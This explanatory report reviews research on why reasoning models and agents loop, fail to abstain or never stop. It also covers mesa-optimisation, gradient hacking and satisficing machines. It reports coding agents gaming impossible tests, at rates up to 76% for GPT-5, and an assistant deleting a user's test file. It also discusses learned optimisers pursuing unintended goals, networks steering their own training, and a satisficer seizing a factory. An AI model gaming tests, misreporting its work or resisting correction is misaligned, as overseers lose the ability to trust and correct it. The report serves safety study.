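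In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem a year later. Leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing premises. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions raised one Qwen3 model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model detected the missing premise in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered many questions that it had identified as unanswerable.

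They then trained models to decide whether a question is answerable *before* trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it isn't. With this method, models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap. The main part of the reward works as follows:

- Abstaining earns 1 if the question is unanswerable and −1 if it is answerable.
- Answering earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is unanswerable with probability u, and the model would always solve an answerable one. Abstaining then earns 2u − 1 on average and answering earns 1 − u, so abstaining is better if u is above ⅔. If the model could not solve the question even if it were answerable, abstaining is better if u is above ½. A reward for correct answers alone gives nothing for abstaining, so even a wild guess is at least as good. Fan and colleagues likewise suspect the usual rewards, which favour correct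 answers and do too little to limit length.

When a problem leaves out necessary information, a model can do something more helpful than refuse. Suppose a problem says that a runner does three 60-metre sprints per session and asks for the weekly distance, but doesn't give the number of sessions per week. The model could ask for that number, or answer that the distance is 180 metres times the number of sessions. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a test of 274 such problems, each checked by a person, that ranks both responses above a plain refusal.

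### Repetition loops

Reasoning models can also get stuck on problems that do have a solution. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

The *temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. At that setting, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model it had learned to imitate looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. If it had imitated the larger model perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning.

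They describe two ways such errors cause loops. In the first, the step that makes progress is hard to learn and an unproductive step is easy to learn. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the beginning 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each a probability of 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice at 30%, so at temperature zero the student goes back every time. If it instead chooses at random according to these probabilities and can keep trying, it eventually takes the correct step, but it needs about seven tries on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher.

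In the second, several steps are equally good, but small errors make the student more likely to choose one of them. At temperature zero, it makes the same choice whenever a similar situation arises. This can resemble a trace that Pipis and colleagues examined, in which a model had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

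A deterministic search that returns to an earlier state must repeat the same steps forever, as the perceptron rule does on contradictory whole-number data. A language model never returns to exactly the same state, because its state includes all the text it has written. The growing record of failed attempts could help it stop repeating itself, but in practice, repeating text makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

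Higher temperatures remove most loops, but the small models still write much longer answers than their teacher models. The randomness also makes separate attempts differ. WalkSAT has a similar trade-off and works best at an intermediate level of noise.

These loops also occur outside the laboratory. According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers advise users to run reasoning models at a high enough temperature to avoid looping, and the public pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contain such advice. This is good evidence that released models loop, but it doesn't show how often. Accounts from individual users are weaker evidence. Some describe coding agents that lose sight of the original request late in a long session, but nobody knows what share of long sessions go this way.

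### Coding tests that no honest solution can pass

Unlike a SAT solver, a coding agent that can't complete its task may find a way to pass the tests without doing what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Since the instructions took priority, any agent that passed must have gamed the test.

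On software repairs, GPT-5 did so in 76% of tasks when one expected value was wrong and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming puzzles with one wrong value, the rate was only 2.9%. More capable models generally had higher rates, but newer Claude models had lower rates than an older one.

Small changes to the conditions had large effects:

- On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report flawed tests.
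- On repairs with contradictory tests, an option to end the task and call for a human lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
- Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average rate on those repairs from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

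An agent that keeps trying completes more of the solvable tasks but also cheats on more of the unsolvable ones. Giving it an acceptable way to stop seems to be the better remedy, since Zhong and colleagues found that doing so reduced performance on solvable tasks relatively little.

The exact rates are less certain than the differences between conditions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study of models trained to misbehave, reused the software repairs but dropped 54 of the 348 tasks with a wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because altering them had broken the test file itself. If the original experiment included the same broken tasks and no model passed them, GPT-5's rate of 54% would rise to about 67% on the sound tasks alone.

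Such experiments can establish how often the behaviour occurs because the researchers know that every task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests were failing. Anecdotes like this show that the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but not how often.

### How often current agents finish

Researchers designed most of these tests to provoke failure, so they are a poor guide to how agents do on ordinary work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure of success called the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

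In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the existing tests contained few tasks that long. METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months.

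An agent that usually circled or drifted could not complete such tasks, so the failures that Hägele and colleagues measured in long attempts did not prevent rapid progress. However, a time horizon does not show whether the failed half of the attempts looped, drifted or ended with a confident mistake.

A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent with a 27-hour horizon has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, which works out to about 2.5%. The agent would then complete 81% of eight-hour tasks, but it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

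Results are worse when no automatic check exists. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's latest tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for the best of six models, but none of the six met the standard for employees on any task.

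In the research tasks, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. Their search stopped too early, whereas a search caught in the self-doubt loop stops too late. A coding agent can see from a failing unit test that it has to continue, but it gets no such signal from a mediocre research plan. Repeated runs would not necessarily expose the problem either, because an agent that submitted the same mediocre plan every time would have an incoherence of zero.

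## Toy models and arguments about goal-directed machines

An agent that produces the same mediocre plan on every attempt reliably heads for one outcome, though not the best one. Whether it is optimising anything depends on whether we define optimisation by where a system ends up or by what happens inside it.

### What counts as an optimiser

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, even after a disturbance. The system includes everything involved, so a house under construction includes the builders as well as the bricks. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

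The essay's first example is a short program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with a starting estimate of 1 and a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the estimate with a moderate positive number while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41. But the objective has a second minimum at −1.41, and the program ends there if the new value is −1. A new value of 16 also leads to −1.41, because the next step overshoots to −0.26. If the new value is 30, the estimates grow without bound.

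What about a system that circles for ever? Flint counts a stable loop as a target set and gives a satellite in orbit as an example. But the same essay says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. The second verdict fits the definition better, and two searches from the start of this report show why:

- On the parabola 5x² with η = 0.2, the search flips between 1 and −1. After a nudge from 1 to 0.9, it flips between 0.9 and −0.9 for ever.
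- On √(1 + x²) with η = 4, the search alternates between 1.73 and −1.73. After a push from 1.73 to 3, it goes to −0.79, 1.69, −1.75 and 1.72, closing in on the old cycle.

Only the second search is an optimising system in this sense, but the height at both of its points is 2, while the minimum is 1. The definition identifies what a system returns to, which may score poorly on the objective its designer wrote down.

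*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A ball rolling into a valley passes Flint's test but doesn't meet this definition. A machine that compared plans for ever and never acted would meet it but fail Flint's test.

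Gradient descent is an optimiser by this standard, and the network it trains might become one too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser* and a network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimiser*. (They took "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", so the term is unrelated to Minsky's mesas.) The two searches can have different objectives. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors happen to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

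Training can converge to a network whose own search circles or never ends. The 2019 paper is mostly theoretical and states that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

### Demons in imperfect search

If a learned optimiser arises, it does so because searching helps with the task. In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, John Wentworth argues that an unwanted process can also arise from flaws in the search itself.

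In the essay's fable, a ball rolls down a hill in many dimensions, with enough random jostling to hop over small bumps. A steep drop lies just behind one such bump, but the bump gets taller as the ball rolls beside it. Where two bumps push the ball in different directions, it follows one of them, so over time it tends to roll beside whatever steers it most strongly. It finishes in a narrow, winding, almost level channel between high walls, with lower ground all around. Wentworth calls these self-reinforcing patterns "demons", though the argument doesn't require them to have intentions.

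One of the essay's three real examples is the origin of life. Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy, roughly by small random changes. Barriers separate many of these states, and some early chemicals happened to raise or lower the barriers in ways that produced more copies of those chemicals. This led to life, which uses enzymes to steer chemical reactions.

The second example is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour. Evolution normally favours genes that help the organism reproduce, but a gene that causes more male births can spread until the species dies out. A reader objected that a shortage of females should make daughters more valuable and so stop the gene. The answer given in the discussion was that the gene can sit on the Y chromosome, which only males carry, so it gains nothing from daughters.

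In the third, a company looks for profitable actions, but its managers choose actions that make them look good. Some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which makes looking good an even worse guide to profit.

These cases show that a search can produce something that works against it. They are weaker evidence about gradient descent, because genes and chemicals make copies of themselves and managers plan ahead. The ball in the fable has one position and makes no copies, and the only selection comes from which bump it happens to follow.

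### The *Tessellating Hills* simulation

*Tessellating Hills*, which the Alignment Newsletter summarises alongside the fable, tests whether a plain search on a fixed function can behave like the ball. The search has one main coordinate, x₀, and 16 side coordinates, all starting at zero. It minimises

L = −x₀ + ε × (x₁ × hills₁ + x₂ × hills₂ + … + x₁₆ × hills₁₆)

Each "hills" function is a sum of five random waves that depends on all 17 coordinates and repeats every 2π units along each. The number ε is 0.0025. The first term always rewards a larger x₀. The other terms add small hills, and each side coordinate's pattern of hills gets stronger as that coordinate moves away from zero.

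Suppose the slope along x₀ is 4 somewhere in a pattern. At x₁ = 1, that pattern opposes the main slope of 1 with a slope of only 0.01, but at x₁ = 100 it can cancel the main slope completely. The start of the search is therefore free of traps, but if a ridge in the first pattern deflects the search towards larger x₁, the ridge grows and deflects it more.

The published run had three phases:

1. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered more or less at random.
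2. From then until about step 4,000, a combination of patterns captured the search. The side coordinates moved far from zero, which strengthened the patterns further.
3. After that, the search stayed in a local valley and x₀ stopped rising.

This objective has no lowest value. If all the side coordinates are zero, L equals −x₀, which falls without limit as x₀ grows. The search stopped even though it could always have reached lower values of L.

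The run ended at step 5,000, so it shows only about 1,000 steps of the halt. Part of the slowdown before the halt comes from the update rule. Apart from the added noise, every move has the same length, so a steep sideways slope reduces the movement along x₀. With a main slope of 1 and a sideways slope of 3, a move advances only 32% of its length along x₀. Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper ground, so it would not lose progress this way.

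Readers then tried other versions. One used a single side coordinate and set ε = 0.1 to make the result easy to plot. The search still got caught, although with some random seeds it avoided this within the usual number of steps. In one of those cases, the ridges happened to lie exactly at right angles to the main direction. Another reader used 1,000 side coordinates and 10,000 steps. That search seemed to be heading for a minimum, but the reader wasn't sure whether the settings suited so large a version.

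The run with one side coordinate makes the demon story less convincing, because a single pattern has nothing to compete with. The search may get caught on the first slanted ridge it meets. To test whether selection matters, someone would need to run the larger version many times and check whether the patterns that steer most strongly dominate more often than the order in which the search meets them would predict.

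### Objections to the demons argument

If snagging on a ridge is enough to count as a demon, demons may be nothing more than ordinary local minima. Wentworth replied that a twisting channel and a simple pit differ only in how the ball gets there, since in the fable the walls compete to steer it. This requires a landscape where a bump that steers the ball now tends to go on steering it later. Wentworth doesn't know what other properties the landscape needs, so the argument can't yet be used to predict where demons will appear. A reader of the Alignment Newsletter suggested that ordinary minima undergo selection too, because searches end most often in those with the largest basins.

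The simulation is also contrived, as its creator agreed. Its feedback is built in, since each coordinate multiplies its own pattern. It shows that a fixed function can capture a search in this way, but not how often this happens in neural network training.

Another reader asked whether simulated annealing, which gradually reduces the noise in a search, would solve the problem. Wentworth thought demons would appear in any imperfect search, though they would look different. He also pointed out that the physical process behind annealing is essentially the one in the metabolism example.

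Restarts are a more troublesome objection. A program can return to a saved state or begin again from a random point, so a trap can delay it but not hold it for ever. If each run independently had a 90% chance of capture, 22 runs would give a 90% chance that at least one escaped. In *Tessellating Hills*, returning to a position saved before step 2,500 would be better than starting again, because it would keep the progress along x₀. Either remedy requires someone to notice the capture, which is easy when a chart goes flat but much harder when progress only slows. The reader who raised this objection added that a physical agent has no such protection, because an opponent can take its resources and use them against it.

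High dimension should also help, since it gives a search more directions in which to escape. The run with 1,000 side coordinates showed no such benefit, though one run isn't conclusive. The p-spin landscapes are a reason for caution, because descent still becomes very slow in them even though nearly all their critical points are saddles.

### Could a trained model exploit gradient descent?

In a more worrying version of the idea, part of a network could deliberately steer the network's training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that gradient descent gives very little opportunity for this.

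Suppose one part of a network raises the loss to protect a goal of its own. Gradient descent computes how much every connected weight contributes to the loss and adjusts them all at once, so it weakens that part, the inputs that feed it and the connections that carry its output. This happens even if keeping the part would lower the loss later, or if weakening it further would make the loss rise suddenly, because the gradient describes only the slope at the current weights.

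Cruder search methods leave more room for changes that make the result worse. Suppose that one change to a network lowers the loss by 5 and another raises it by 1. An evolutionary method that tries both together gets a net improvement of 4 and may keep both. Gradient descent keeps the first and reverses the second, at least when the steps are small and the two changes don't interact. Conjecture concludes that better optimisation methods may make training safer as well as more effective.

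The essay's conclusion rests partly on failed attempts to build a toy gradient hacker by hand, which, according to the essay, may reflect too little imagination. The argument also concerns an idealised method on data that the model can't influence. It doesn't rule out what happened in *Tessellating Hills*, where the search followed the local slope into a trap without anything shielding itself or bargaining.

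### A goal with no best option

A machine can also fail to finish because its goal has no best option. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever. Whatever day the owner considers, the next day is better, so an owner who always waits for the better day never opens the bottle and gets nothing.

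The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) states the puzzle more exactly. At time n, an agent can either produce n units of value and end the game, or postpone. Postponing always makes more value available, so an agent that wants the most postpones forever and produces nothing. The search on e⁻ˣ also has no minimum to reach, but it gets closer to the best value with every step, while this agent stays at zero.

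*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this kind of jump a discontinuity at infinity. One of its main examples comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, she has to leave Eden. Whatever she decides about the others, one more slice never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so each slice seems worth taking, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

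If the wine might be lost, there can again be a best day to drink it. Suppose the wine gains one unit of quality a day and the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day. The expected value of waiting n days is then n × 0.99ⁿ, which peaks at about 37 units around day 100. But if the quality doubles every day, the expected value keeps rising for ever. The bottle has only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 days, yet waiting even longer still has a higher expected value.

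Real machines face finite versions of the problem. Pollock's *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first is slightly better. Delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, but adding recharging to the first plan makes that plan the better one again. Nearly any plan can be extended like this, so Pollock concludes that there is usually no best plan. A plan for the robot's entire future couldn't be extended, but it would have to cover some 10⁹⁰ situations even if the robot distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings.

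Pollock therefore wants the machine to merge the plans it has adopted into a master plan, and to revise it whenever it finds an improvement. The robot can deliver the document today and go on planning tomorrow. The wine example is harder because opening the bottle ends all further improvement. Much of the trouble with having no best option comes from choices the machine can't revise.

### Preferences that form a loop

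A reasoner can also circle among a few options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers. Starting with C and $100, he trades for B, then A, then C again, which leaves him with $97. After 33 laps he has one dollar left. A majority vote can circle in the same way.

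Loops can be longer and less obvious. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he is paid $10,000 if he turns it up by one setting, and he can never turn it down again. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would rather have stayed at 0. Like gradient descent, he compares only nearby candidates, but his preferences form a loop, so no single height can fall with every step he prefers.

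### Endless checking

A machine may never stop working, even if its goal has a clear end point. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine with the goal of making at least a million paperclips. Its sensors and memory could be wrong, so it never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. If it has no other goal, it has a reason to keep making paperclips in case it has miscounted. A machine whose goal is instead to make exactly a million has a reason to keep counting them.

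How long the machine keeps checking depends on how much value it loses with each recount. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first batch falls short, and each recount independently misses a shortfall 10% of the time. After four recounts that find nothing wrong, the chance of a shortfall is about one in a million. If the machine loses a millionth of the goal's value with each recount, a fifth recount isn't worth making. If it loses a trillionth, it stops after ten. The number of recounts grows slowly as the loss shrinks, so even a small loss is enough to end the checking, though the machine never stops if recounting loses it nothing.

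The scale of the checks may matter more than their number. If all the recounts rely on the same faulty camera, repeating them achieves nothing, and the machine has a reason to build other instruments. If it values only paperclips, it gives no weight to people's need for the same materials.

### Satisficing, deadlines and limits on effort

One possible remedy is to *satisfice*, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. The wine's owner might settle for any quality of 10 units or more. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when the wine reaches 10 units, waiting is also good enough, because at least 10 units will still be available tomorrow. Satisficing therefore permits opening the bottle on day 10 but never requires it.

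The owner can avoid this by judging whole strategies instead of single steps. "Open on day 10" and "open on day 50" both meet the standard, while "never open" fails because it yields nothing. The owner has to keep to the plan, even though waiting looks better when the day comes. An irrevocable commitment, which Arntzenius and colleagues call *binding*, would ensure this. Eve could likewise bind herself to a fixed number of slices. Binding doesn't supply a best strategy, because there is always a better day than the one the owner names. A maximiser that had to choose the day in advance might search for ever for a larger number.

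Satisficing has other weaknesses. If nothing meets the standard, the search goes on without end, as some SAT solvers do when a formula has no solution. Bostrom noted that a satisficer may choose any option that meets the standard, including a drastic one. A machine that needs only a 95% chance of having made a million paperclips can reach that chance by ordering them from a factory or by seizing the factory.

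A deadline of day 100 makes day 100 the best day to drink the wine. A deadline of "before midnight" would still leave no best choice for a maximiser that could act at any instant, because there is no last moment before midnight. A more serious problem is that on day 100 the owner would still gain by waiting another day. If a machine can change its own deadline, its goal gives it a reason to postpone it. A deadline may also interrupt a task at a bad point, such as halfway through replacing a database.

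Limits on effort work in a similar way. A machine limited to four recounts stops after four, but the limit covers only what its designers thought to count. If they limit its computing steps, the machine may get another system to do the work. A better limit would depend on the task, such as stopping when further search would improve the result too little to justify the effort. But the machine would then have to estimate how much further search would help and, as with random SAT formulas, it may have little basis for doing so.

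### Does getting stuck make a machine safer?

A machine that halts can't complete a harmful plan, and one that postpones acting for ever may do nothing. If Hägele and colleagues are right that errors on long tasks scatter, those errors may also not push towards any one outcome. Flint's definition suggests another advantage of systems that don't converge, which is that people can redirect them. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, but a system that reliably returns to its target after a disturbance may also undo attempts to correct it or switch it off.

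Many searches that never converge still involve a lot of activity. Bostrom's machine keeps acting because it can't finish. Flint notes that a person trying to make money has no upper limit to reach, and such a person can have large effects on the world without ever finishing. Even a machine that waits in order to achieve more later may be active, because, unlike EverBetter Wine, which improves by itself, its prospects may depend on gathering resources in the meantime.

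Which search gets stuck also matters. If training stalls before a model has learned to behave well, the failure to converge is itself dangerous. And if Conjecture is right, unwanted learned processes persist more easily under a weaker training method.

Accidental failures are also an unreliable safeguard because developers have good reason to fix them. Developers already advise users to raise the temperature when a reasoning model loops, and the length of tasks that agents can complete has been growing quickly. A machine could get stuck throughout years of testing, then stop getting stuck after an upgrade that nobody thought was relevant to safety.

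Developers can test a stopping option that they build in deliberately. In *ImpossibleBench*, the option to call for a human made some models cheat far less but had a much smaller effect on another, so a model may have a way to stop and still not use it.
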